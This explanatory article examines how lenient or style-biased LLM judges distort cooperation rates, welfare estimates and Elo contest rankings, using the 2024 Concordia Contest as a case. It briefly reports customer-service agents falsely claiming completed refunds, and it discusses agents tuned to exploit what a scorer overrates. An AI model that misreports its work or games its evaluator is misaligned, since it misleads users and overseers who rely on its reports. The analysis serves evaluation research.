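Leniency is a judge's tendency to give higher scores than a stated reference standard supports. The reference may be a known outcome, such as the number of coins in the village chest, or the ratings of people who read the same transcripts. Researchers need to say which one they mean, because the two can disagree. If Dan promises to pay and then keeps his coins, the coin count shows that he didn't cooperate, but a human rater may still give him some credit for the promise.

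Two rates describe a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of truly cooperative episodes that the judge accepts as cooperative. Specificity is the share of truly uncooperative episodes that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

### Forty rounds of negotiation

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) comes close to measuring these rates on negotiation transcripts. In its game, two agents discuss how to share a pool of resources and then each buy from it. If they ask for more than the pool holds, neither gets anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled what happened in each round using a general rubric, and Claude Opus 4.6 used a more specialised one for a few difficult labels. The researchers compared some of these labels with human ones on 40 rounds. The counts in the table are derived from the percentages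 and agreement statistics in the paper.

| Label | Judge | Rounds humans marked | Rounds the judge marked | Rounds both marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agents cleared up a misunderstanding | Gemini | 6 | 19 | 4 |
| The agents cleared up a misunderstanding | Opus | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| An agent retreated to a poorer plan | Gemini | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| An agent retreated to a poorer plan | Opus | 17 | 19 | 15 |
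| An agent broke a public commitment | Gemini | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Both judges were more lenient than humans about misunderstandings. Gemini rejected 19 of the 34 rounds that humans had rejected on that label, a specificity of 56%, and Opus's specificity was 68%. Gemini also missed 10 of the 17 retreats. But Opus marked slightly more retreats than the humans did, and Gemini's count of broken commitments was about right. So the direction of the error depended on the label and on the combination of judge and rubric.

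Yao and colleagues point out that recognising when a misunderstanding has been cleared up takes the most inference, because one agent has to correct the other, who then has to adopt the correction. The judges may have given credit for the attempt alone. All these percentages are rough because they come from only 40 rounds across ten games.

Other studies of interacting agents report only how well a judge's ordering matches that of human raters. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had eight judge models count lies in 96 negotiation transcripts, and their counts correlated with human counts at between 0.21 and 0.76. *Colosseum* (2026) compared a collusion judge with three human raters on 36 transcripts. The rank agreement was 0.67 with a simple rubric, but 0.37 and 0.42 with two more complex ones. Correlation and rank agreement ignore the level of the scores, so neither result shows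 whether the judges were lenient.

### High acceptance and poor rejection

Clearer measurements of both rates come from outside social simulation. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to judge feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts marked the feedback from six of the models, and most judges accepted more than 96% of the items the experts had marked valid but rejected less than 25% of those marked invalid. The researchers call this agreeableness bias.

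A judge like this can look accurate. Only about 7.5% of the feedback that the experts marked was invalid, so a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would be right about 91% of the time. A program that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) found a milder version of the problem in models that judged agents' behaviour. The agents attempted about 1,300 tasks on websites and computers, and the study compared the judges' verdicts with those of scripts that checked the results. Gemini 2.5 Lite accepted 96% of the successful attempts but rejected only 34% of the failures. GPT-5 did best of the 14 models tested, accepting 86% of the successes and rejecting 78% of the failures. Later models may do better. The bias was worse when a weak model judged a strong agent. If the same is true of social simulations, the most capable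 agents' defections will be the hardest for a judge to catch.

### Where the extra credit comes from

A judge may credit an agent for actions it only claimed to take. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this with customer-service agents whose actions change a database. Some agents told customers that a refund had gone through when the database held no record of one. Three judge models rated attempts with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher on a 0-to-1 completion scale, regardless of what had happened. When the judges compared a false claim of success with an honest admission of failure, they usually rated the honest agent as the bigger failure, although neither had completed the task.

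Confident language can't fully explain why judges mistake false successes for real ones. Removing the agent's last message raised the best judge's ability to tell them apart only from 0.58 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a second set of tasks, the agents wrote no closing messages and the judges still did poorly. They seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success.

A false report of a deed also differs from a broken promise, which is the more common problem in a social dilemma. Gemini found six of the eight broken commitments that humans had marked and raised three false alarms, so it didn't simply accept what the agents said. It could compare each promise with a short list of purchases. Advani's judges had to work out from technical records whether anything had changed, which may be why they did worse. A simulation that prints each villager's payment next to the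 conversation would give its judge the easier task.

The evidence that judges reward a polite tone is less direct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including sentiment and flattery, and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. A test of politeness in a social dilemma would need to show the judge the same defection with and without an apology. There is also some evidence against a strong effect. A judge swayed by manners should show a large halo effect, in which one good quality raises the scores for unrelated ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade student essays, found no credible sign that their halo effect was larger than that of trained human raters.

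Designers can try to stop politeness from offsetting bad conduct in an agent's score. The prompt for reputation scores in *PieArena* tells the judge to score politeness separately from integrity, and to cap integrity at 35 out of 100 if an agent clearly deceived its partner.

Judges also give agents more credit than the record supports. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a judge model scored 1,080 rubric items from 0 to 2. They agreed exactly on 91.8% of the items. In the most common disagreement, the judge gave full credit (2) for a criterion that the psychologists scored as partly met (1). Andrade and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a judge accepted an answer that nothing in the agent's record supported. In the strike game, a lenient judge might count a worker who left at noon as a full striker.

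Missing evidence can also count against the agent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) classified the mistakes of judges that evaluate agents operating phones. Some judges accepted partly completed tasks, but others rejected completed ones because the final screenshot didn't show the change.

Finally, a judge may avoid low scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which models crowded their scores towards the middle of the scale. This makes a judge lenient only towards bad agents, because it also lowers the scores of good ones. Andrade and colleagues found something closer to general leniency, with verdicts bunched at the favourable end across 28 scoring templates. The choice of scale also mattered on web tasks, where judges rejected 47% of the failures when they could also answer "partial success", but only 36% when they had to choose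 between success and failure. Judges seem to use the middle option for failures that they are reluctant to label as failures.

### From 30% to 46%

Suppose that agents truly cooperate in 30 out of 100 episodes, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.75. It accepts 96% of the 30 cooperative episodes, which is 28.8 on average. It also wrongly accepts 25% of the other 70, which adds 17.5. The observed cooperation rate is therefore about 46%, although the true rate is 30%. In general,

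$$\text{observed rate} = \text{Se}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the true rate, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. Jain and colleagues use the same formula for the share of feedback that a judge accepts as valid. Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-\text{Sp}) + (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,\pi$$

With the assumed values, the expected measured rate is $0.25 + 0.71\pi$, where $\pi$ is the true cooperation rate. Agents that never cooperate get a rate of 25%, and the difference between any two agents shrinks to 71% of its true size. If one agent cooperates 30% of the time and another 50%, the expected measured rates are 46.3% and 60.5%, a gap of 14.2 points instead of 20. The agents stay in the right order on average, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from noise.

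*Judging the Judges* (2024), an early study of leniency, offers a helpful way to think about these numbers. It treats a judge as applying the criteria in some share of cases, $P_c$, and guessing in the rest, with a probability $P_+$ of guessing in the agent's favour. Then

$$\text{Se}=P_c+(1-P_c)P_+,\qquad \text{Sp}=P_c+(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

Adding the two equations gives $P_c=\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$, which is the factor by which differences shrink. The judge in the example behaves as if it applied the standard 71% of the time and answered "cooperative" in 86% of the remaining cases. Its guesses pull every agent's rate towards 86%, so agents that cooperate more often than that get a rate slightly below their true one.

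The next table applies the formula to rates that researchers have measured on code feedback and computer tasks, so the results show what would happen if judges were equally lenient about cooperation.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate when the true rate is 30% | Observed rate when the true rate is 50% | Gap (true gap: 20 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assumed judge | 0.96 | 0.75 | 46.3% | 60.5% | 14.2 points |
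| GPT-5, computer tasks | 0.86 | 0.78 | 41.2% | 54.0% | 12.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite, computer tasks | 0.96 | 0.34 | 75.0% | 81.0% | 6.0 points |
| A judge at the limits Jain and colleagues report | 0.96 | 0.25 | 81.3% | 85.5% | 4.2 points |

GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes in the agents' favour than the assumed judge, and more against them. Its observed rates are closer to the truth, but it shrinks the gap between agents more. A researcher who wants to know how often agents cooperate might therefore prefer GPT-5, but the assumed judge would be better for only comparing agents.

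Leniency is most likely to hide defection completely when defection is rare. If an agent defects $n$ times and the judge's errors are independent, the judge misses every defection with probability $(1-\text{Sp})^n$, where Sp is the judge's specificity. The assumed judge, with a specificity of 0.75, misses a single defection 25% of the time but misses all of five defections only about 0.1% of the time. With a specificity of 0.25, these figures rise to 75% and 24%. The judge may therefore miss the only defection an agent commits, even if it comes when the stakes are highest.

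False alarms make rare defections even harder to find. Suppose an agent defects in 50 of 1,000 episodes. The assumed judge catches about 37 or 38 of these defections, but it also wrongly flags 38 of the 950 cooperative episodes. The reported defection rate is then about 7.6% instead of 5%, and about half of the flagged episodes are cooperative. Someone who read only the flagged transcripts would also miss a quarter of the defections.

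### Inflated welfare

Errors in the cooperation rate carry over to any estimate of group welfare calculated from the judge's verdicts. In the village with the common chest, the four villagers together end up with 40 coins if nobody pays, and each villager who pays adds 10. At a true cooperation rate of 30%, an average of 1.2 villagers pay and the village has 52 coins. At the observed rate of 46.3%, it would appear to have 58.5.

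The verdicts can also hide who gained at whose expense. Suppose that Alice alone keeps her coins, but the judge counts her as having paid. A payoff rule applied to that verdict gives all four villagers 20 coins each, when Alice actually has 25 and her neighbours have 15 each. Leniency has raised her cooperation score, lowered her recorded payoff and hidden her neighbours' losses. In a game with a threshold, such as the strike, one wrong verdict can change the total payoff far more. If the simulation tracks the coins itself, the researcher can avoid these errors by calculating welfare from the coins.

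### When an intervention changes how agents talk

Researchers often want to know whether an intervention, such as a new prompt or a chance to gossip, makes agents more cooperative. If the judge's two rates stay the same, leniency makes the effect look smaller, so a true rise from 30% to 50% appears as a rise of 14.2 points. It doesn't create an apparent improvement when cooperation hasn't changed.

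That protection disappears if the intervention also changes how agents talk. Suppose a new prompt makes agents speak warmly about the common good without changing what they do. The true cooperation rate stays at 30%, but the judge now labels more defections as cooperation, so its specificity falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The observed rate rises from 46.3% to 56.8%, an apparent gain of 10.5 points.

An intervention that makes agents more honest can lower the observed cooperation rate even when agents cooperate more. If defectors start to admit what they've done, the judge's specificity might rise to 0.90. The observed rate would then fall from 46.3% to 44.4% while the true rate rose from 30% to 40%, and a researcher relying on the observed rate would conclude that the intervention had failed.

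The specificities in these examples are assumed, but Advani provides evidence that wording alone can change verdicts. In a preliminary test, he rewrote honest admissions of failure to sound like confident reports of success. Judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases, although the agents' actions were the same.

Anchor transcripts wouldn't reveal this problem, because they show whether the judge has changed. Here the judge and rubric are the same, but the agents talk differently. A researcher would need to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately on transcripts from before and after the intervention.

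### Judges that are too harsh

Leniency is common in these studies but not universal. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that LLM essay judges differed widely in severity, much as untrained human raters do. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) had both GPT-5-mini and people score reports that GPT-5-mini had written about bias in criminal sentencing. The model scored its own reports slightly lower than the people did overall, by 0.05, and much lower on how well they explained the limitations of their data (0.75 against 0.94).

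Judges do not consistently favour their own family of models. In *PieArena*, GPT judges counted slightly more lies by GPT agents than the other judges did, while Grok and Claude judges counted slightly fewer by agents of their own families.

A prompt can make a judge stricter. Andrade and colleagues had the judge describe good performance on a task before it saw what the agent did. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rejected 76% of failures, up from 55%, but accepted 88% of successes, down from 94%. GPT-5 rejected 87% of failures, up from 78%, and its acceptance rate for successes fell by only one percentage point.

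A misleading prompt can make a judge wrongly reject an agent's work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that checked a database and found strong evidence that an agent had completed its task. The judge had also been told that an expert had verified the agent's failure. It deferred to the expert and answered "no".

Asking the judge narrow questions may reduce errors in both directions. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), which tests how groups of agents handle private information, the judge makes itemised decisions about the conversation and code computes the scores from them. Two of the researchers checked these decisions in 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of them correct. But a judge with high accuracy can still be poor at detecting whichever outcome is rare, as the code-feedback results show.

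Judges sometimes appear too harsh because of the reference they are scored against. In one kind of task that Andrade and colleagues describe, an agent has to buy the cheapest product of a certain type. The benchmark's script accepts an agent that buys the first search result without comparing prices, if that happens to be the right product. A judge that rejects the purchase because the agent didn't compare prices counts as too harsh, though many shoppers would agree with the judge.

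Human raters aren't a neutral standard either. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. People also hardly agree with one another on some qualities. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts rated how satisfied the parties to a simulated dispute were, and their agreement was only 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority verdict was 0.36.

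Lenient human raters would distort the estimate of the judge's leniency, though disagreement among raters doesn't prove that they are lenient. Suppose the true cooperation rate is 30% and the judge reports 46%. If the raters report 40%, the judge appears 6 points too lenient instead of 16. If they report 50%, it appears too harsh.

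## How scoring errors change contest rankings

A contest only needs to rank the agents correctly, so an equal error in every agent's score usually does no harm. But if the scorer favours some agents over others, even a small error can change the result of a close contest.

### How Elo ratings work

Elo ratings turn a record of wins and losses into one number per agent. If agents A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of matches that A should win is

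$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two agents with equal ratings should each win half of their matches against each other. An agent should win 64% of its matches against an opponent rated 100 points lower, 76% against one rated 200 points lower, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower.

After a match, the rating changes according to how far the result differed from the expected one:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

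Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings change. Carnegie Mellon University teaching material on rating American football teams uses a $K$ of 20. With that value, if two agents rated 1500 meet, the winner rises to 1510 and the loser falls to 1490. An agent rated 1700 gains about 5 points for beating one rated 1500 but loses about 15 if it is beaten.

A program can run a "match" between two agents that never met by comparing the scores they earned in the same scenario and counting the higher one as a win. The size of the lead makes no difference, so 0.90 against 0.20 counts the same as 0.52 against 0.50. Comparing scores this way let Smith and colleagues rank agents across the Concordia Contest's scenarios, whose raw scores weren't comparable.

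Ignoring the margin of each win also protects the ranking from some scoring errors. If a scorer exaggerates or understates the gaps between agents' scores in one scenario but keeps the agents in the right order, the same agents still win.

### Equal errors and errors tied to style

Suppose agent A is blunt, agent B is courteous, and A is slightly better at the task. The table shows their scores from an accurate scorer, from one that adds the same amount to both, and from one that gives extra credit for courtesy.

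| Scorer | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Adds 0.05 to both | 0.55 | 0.51 | +0.04 |
| Adds 0.02 to A and 0.08 to B | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.02 |

The equal error leaves A's lead as it was. The error tied to style puts B first. If $q$ stands for an agent's true score and $e$ for the scorer's error, B overtakes A whenever

$$e_B - e_A > q_A - q_B$$

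In the example, the error favors B by 0.06, which is more than A's true lead of 0.04, so B ranks above A. The closer two agents are in ability, the smaller the error that can reverse their ranking.

Elo can turn this small error into a large difference in ratings. Suppose each agent's score is normally distributed across episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With the accurate scorer, A wins about 61% of the comparisons, a lead of 79 points. With the scorer that favours courtesy, A wins about 44% and ends up 39 points behind. Running more episodes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

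A large error in a single scenario distorts an Elo ranking less than a ranking by averages. Suppose a contest has 14 scenarios and the scorer gives B 0.70 too much in one of them. B's average rises by 0.05, enough to overturn A's lead of 0.04. In an Elo ranking, the error can give B extra wins only in that scenario's matches. Elo is more vulnerable to a small bias in every scenario, because such a bias can change the results of many close matches.

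Fixed rules can also treat agents differently because of their style. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the release notes for the Concordia library, lists a bug that the developers fixed in October 2024, during the contest. Two components, one for payoffs and one for inventories, crashed if the text of an agent's attempted action contained a colon followed by a space. An agent that often introduced its speech with a colon could therefore trigger a crash that an agent with a plainer style would avoid. A crash is easier to notice than a judge's preference for courtesy, which produces an ordinary-looking score.

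### When wins become ties

An error that is the same for every agent can still change the ranking if the scale has a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, A should score 0.97 and B should score 0.93. If the scorer adds 0.08 to both, both agents get 1.00, and they tie when A should have won.

The effect on the ratings depends on how the software treats ties. Scorio, a software library for ranking models, can skip ties or count them as draws, worth half a win to each side. It can also count a tie as a draw when both models succeed and skip it when both fail.

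Suppose that A truly wins eight of ten matches against B, giving it a rating lead of 241 points. Generous scoring turns four of A's wins and its one narrow loss into ties, leaving four wins, one loss and five ties. If the ties count as draws, A scores 6.5 out of 10 and its lead shrinks to 108. If the software skips them, A has won four out of five and keeps its full lead. Skipping the ties preserves the lead here only because they replaced wins and losses in the same proportion as in the full record. If all five ties had replaced wins for A, skipping them would leave three wins and two losses, and a lead of only 70.

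A high average score leaves little room for differences between agents, even before ties appear. In the study that introduced the AMPO training method, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 8.19 out of 10 for goal completion on SOTOPIA, so no agent could beat it by more than 22%. On the benchmark's hard tasks GPT-4o scored 6.97, so another agent could do up to 43% better. A contest meant to separate strong agents needs tasks on which they can still fail.

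Payoff rules also produce ties. In the strike game, every worker gets one of only four payoffs (0, 3, 5 or 8), so many comparisons will end in ties. Those ties are correct because the agents did equally well under the rule. When a judge gives two agents the top score, however, the tie may hide a difference that the rubric was supposed to measure.

### Agents tuned to the scorer

So far, the agents' styles have been accidental. In a contest or a training run, developers change their agents in response to the scores, so they may select for whatever the scorer overrates.

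The AMPO study shows how this can happen in training. AMPO extends a method called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to the same situation and a language-model evaluator assesses how far each one advances the agent's goal. GRPO then gives each answer an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

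Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. If the evaluator adds the same amount to every reward, the mean rises by that amount and the advantages stay the same. An error tied to style does change the advantages. If four answers are equally good and deserve 0.5, but the evaluator gives the wordiest one 0.6, its advantage is about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6. A reward of 0.51 would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. So when answers are equally good, even a slight preference can produce a strong training signal.

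The length penalty that Wang and colleagues added guards against one such preference, but only because they had noticed it.

Their results also show why it matters which agents a study compares. Their best agents scored 15.6% higher than GPT-4o, and AMPO beat GRPO by 7.0% with reasoning that was 32.8% shorter. The comparison with GRPO is fairer if both methods trained on the same evaluator's rewards, since both then had the same chance to learn what it scores highly. GPT-4o didn't have this training, so some of the 15.6% gap may come from the agents learning what language-model evaluators score highly.

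Scoring the trained agents with other judges can show whether their ranking depends on how harshly one judge scores, but not whether all the judges share the preference that the agents learned to exploit during training.

People can tune an agent to a scorer without any training by submitting many versions. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions, and the scorer's errors, which depend on each version's style, have a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score will be about 0.056 too high on average. This advantage will probably remain when the organisers run the agent again, because the errors come from its style, whereas it would disappear if they were random noise.

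Contests usually guard against overfitting by holding back some scenarios until the end. This shows whether an agent has overfitted to the practice scenarios, but if the same scorer marks the final, it doesn't show whether the agent has learned what that scorer tends to reward.

### The 2024 Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024, is useful for studying these problems because Smith and colleagues published full rankings by several methods. The contest had 197 participants and 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered a final agent.

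Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which could store memories, make calculations and set the model's prompts, with a fixed limit on model calls per step. Sharing one model kept richer teams from winning with a better one. But the results come from a small 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do.

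The agents played in five kinds of simulated world, which the organisers call substrates:

- **Pub Coordination:** friends try to end up in the same pub, though they prefer different ones and a pub may close without warning.
- **Haggling:** fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- **Labor Collective Action:** workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wages, while a labour organiser and a boss try to influence them.
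- **State Formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and have to keep their own villagers on side.
- **Reality Show:** contestants talk and then play small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

Each scenario combined one of these worlds with background agents that the team hadn't written. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent made up most of the population. In visitor mode, the tested agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others. An agent that cooperates well with its own copies may do badly as a visitor, so the two modes test different abilities. Most background agents were open to cooperation, but the organisers included some that weren't, to see whether the tested agents would let themselves be exploited.

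During the development phase, from September to November 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day for automatic scoring. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and found a mean of 0.426. Results varied greatly by scenario, with an average close to 0.9 in one of them. A generous scorer would be most likely to create ties in that scenario.

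Teams tuned their agents to the results by watching the leaderboard, copying trends among the leaders and comparing versions through their submissions. One team used an evolutionary search to choose its agent's personality traits. If the scorer gave certain personalities higher scores, such a search could have found them. Several participants said that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to particular scenarios. The drop does not show that the scorer was unbiased, because an agent can lose the advantage it gained from tuning to the practice scenarios and still benefit from the scorer's biases.

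### What did the contest's scores measure?

Smith and colleagues describe the scoring in three ways that don't obviously match. In the formal protocol, they count the agents that play jointly cooperative strategies; in the appendix, they refer to a "language model-based reward model"; and in the analysis, they rescale scores using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum.

The first account describes an ideal, and Smith and colleagues say that limits on time and computing forced some compromises. Its measure can give a different order from individual returns, as the five-worker strike game shows:

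| | Eva works while three others strike | All five strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eva's payoff | 8 | 5 |
| Eva's payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Share of workers who cooperate | 60% | 100% |

Eva gets a higher payoff when she works, but the outcome scores higher on the protocol's measure when she strikes. The organisers had designed their scenarios to avoid such conflicts.

The second and third accounts are compatible if the contest applied payoff rules to a language model's reading of the outcome. The raw scores also suggest that the contest used a formula. Some were minus infinity, which Smith and colleagues replaced with the scenario's minimum. A judge model that marks a transcript on a fixed scale is unlikely to return minus infinity, but a program might.

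According to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the developers added code for calculating payoffs in a coordination game shortly before the contest, as well as scripts for evaluating submissions and computing their Elo ratings. The library also had a payoff component based on Schelling's diagrams, with a function that returned scores, and an inventory component that used a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The contest ran on version 1.8.9, which updated the evaluation scripts for the final phase.

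Based on these notes, explicit payoff rules probably produced at least some of the scores. The notes don't show which component scored which scenario, or how much a language model had to interpret first. To find out, someone would have to trace a score through the 1.8.9 code for each of the five worlds. Until then, it would be wrong to cite the contest as an example of either purely rule-based scoring or pure judging.

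The contest's main finding about ability came from a statistical model of the results, which suggested that skill at persuasion was the main thing separating the top agents from the organisers' baseline agent. An agent that persuades the other workers to strike has earned its score. But if a language model also interpreted the outcome, persuasive writing might have influenced the scorer too, and the results can't separate the two effects.

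Smith and colleagues used a language model as a judge elsewhere in their analysis, but not to rank the agents. It summarised the agents' behaviour and rated them from 1 to 5 on ten traits, such as fairness and empathy. In one Haggling transcript, a merchant called Maeve says she paid two coins each for her apples, then offers them for one and a half and later for one and a quarter. The model's summary describes her as flexible and patient, and the outcome as a "pragmatic agreement". If Maeve was telling the truth about her costs, a profit-based rule would give her a loss of three-quarters of a coin per apple at the last price she offered. Another merchant, Ivy, failed to make a deal, but the model still described her as having strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent.

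Smith and colleagues report that higher trait ratings were associated with higher returns overall. This comes close to scoring the same episodes in two ways, but it doesn't test a judge against a payoff rule, because the ratings covered traits instead of success and a language model may also have influenced the returns.

### One set of results, five rankings

Even with perfect scores, the organisers would have had to decide how to combine them into a ranking. Besides Elo, they tried several methods from voting theory, which treat the agents as candidates and the results as votes.

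Copeland's method gives an agent one point for every rival it beats in a majority of their comparisons, and half a point for every rival it ties with. Ranked Pairs accepts head-to-head victories in order, from most to least decisive, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or the random mix of agents, that no rival would beat on average. It ranks those agents first, removes them and repeats. The last method, which Smith and colleagues describe as experimental, applies the same lotteries to each run separately instead of first averaging repeated runs.

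Such methods can produce different rankings from the same scores. For example, suppose three agents play five scenarios. A finishes first, B second and C third in three of them. In the other two, B finishes first, C second and A third.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals beaten in a majority of scenarios | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individual comparisons won (out of 10) | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Copeland's method puts A first because A beats each rival by three scenarios to two. Elo ratings fitted to all the comparisons put B first because B wins seven of its ten comparisons. A is the better choice for someone who wants the agent that usually beats any given rival, and B is better for someone who wants to avoid last places.

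The contest's tables show the same kind of disagreement. The first five columns of ranks come from the evaluation phase, and the last shows the Elo ranking in the final. The table lists tied agents in their published order.

| Agent | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without aggregation | Final, by Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cgcal (contest winner) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
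| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 |
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 | – |

The choice of ranking method determined who reached the final. The organisers took the top five submissions by Elo. If they had chosen the five by Ranked Pairs or the method without aggregation, cgcal would have missed the final, which it won. With the lotteries or Copeland's method, v2v_agent would have qualified.

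In Smith and colleagues' tables for the evaluation phase, the winner, cgcal, ranks fourth by Elo and second by Copeland's method. This contradicts their statement that the winner was never among the top five submissions in that phase.

The Elo ratings were also close together. The leader had 1588 and the last agent 1412, which means the leader should win 73% of matches between them. The fifth-placed agent, which took the last place in the final, had 1562 and the sixth had 1558, so the higher-rated agent should win 50.6% of the time. Either chance or a scorer's slight preference for the sixth agent's style could have reversed their order.

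This closeness explains why sources appear to disagree about how many agents beat the baselines. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organisers' announcement of the results, says that 15 submissions outperformed the best baseline, and 15 do rank above the rational agent by Elo. But when Smith and colleagues used a regression model to account for uncertainty, only five were significantly better than the rational agent.

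### The final

In the final, the five qualifiers and the rational agent played against one another. MegaMind had the highest Elo rating in the evaluation phase but came last in the final, behind a baseline that had ranked 15 places below it.

Its rating fell from 1588 to 1433, but these numbers aren't directly comparable. An Elo rating describes an agent's strength relative to the agents in the same pool, and the average in both phases was 1500. The six finalists had averaged about 1556 in the evaluation phase. Subtracting the difference gives the ratings they would have had in the final if nothing else had changed:

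| Agent | Expected rating in the final | Actual rating | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cgcal | 1508 | 1561 | +53 |
| rational agent | 1421 | 1459 | +38 |
| MegaMind | 1532 | 1433 | −99 |

MegaMind still did much worse than expected, though its last place is partly a result of using Elo. All three voting methods that Smith and colleagues applied to the final ranked it fourth. These methods gave the same first three places as Elo, so cgcal's victory is much more certain than the order below third.

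The agents' designs may explain the change. MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. The agent cgcal looked for common ground with the others while tracking its own expected profit. Countering may have worked well against the organisers' background agents and badly against other strong submissions, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The five evaluation rankings differ because the methods combine results differently, and the final ranking differs because the agents had new opponents, so none of these changes in rank measures scoring error. Large scoring errors could exist even if all the rankings agreed, for example if the scorer consistently favoured one agent's style. Somebody would have to score the same transcripts again by another method to detect them.

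### A change of model during the contest

In a survey that 20 teams answered, participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted their baselines for comparing agents. Smith and colleagues don't say whether this model scored the agents or generated their behaviour. If it scored them, a team's score could have changed even though its agent behaved as before, which is the rubric drift that anchor transcripts can reveal. If it generated their behaviour, the agents would have behaved differently.

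The software changed during the contest as well. Ecosyste.ms lists an October change to how a common memory component retrieved information, with a warning that agents using it might behave differently. In November, days before the development phase ended, the developers fixed a bug in the Schelling payoffs component that had prevented some players from seeing outcomes. These changes make it unsafe to compare September scores with November ones. The final ranking could still be fair if the organisers ran all the final agents with the same version.

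Some participants also felt that the Elo ratings didn't match their intuitive idea of cooperation. The original announcement, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, had said that submissions would be ranked on their average returns. The switch to Elo probably doesn't explain much of the mismatch, because the two rankings were closely aligned, according to Smith and colleagues. A more likely reason is that both rankings reward an agent for its own success.

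### Scoring in other contests

The contest's predecessor did not use language models for scoring. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition for reinforcement learners in four of the Melting Pot worlds. The organisers ranked teams by the average reward their agents earned in the games. They normalised the scores against the best and worst baselines from earlier work, so a score above 1 meant that a team had beaten the best baseline.

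The evaluation used 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight scored above 1, and Trivedi and colleagues found little overlap between the confidence intervals of the leading teams. Teams could still look for weaknesses in the rules, and some did well with hard-coded strategies, but none could gain by writing politely, because the rewards depended only on events in the game.

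The trade-off for that advantage was that the Melting Pot agents couldn't make promises or negotiate in words, which is much of what the Concordia Contest was designed to test.

OASYS's *MOASEI 2026*, a later contest, also uses simulated tasks, including fighting wildfires and defending computer networks, without a language-model society. It ranks the agents separately in each configuration of a task. With $n$ agents, the one in place $k$ receives $n-(k-1)$ points, so first place gets $n$ and last place gets 1. The agent with the most points in total wins.

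In the example with three agents and five scenarios, this rule gives A 11 points, B 12 and C 7, so B wins, as it does under Elo. An error that is equal for all agents leaves the points unchanged, but an error that swaps two agents with adjacent ranks in one configuration moves a point from one to the other. If a scorer wrongly placed A ahead of C in one of A's bad scenarios, A would have 12 points and tie with B.

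## Checking and correcting a judge's scores

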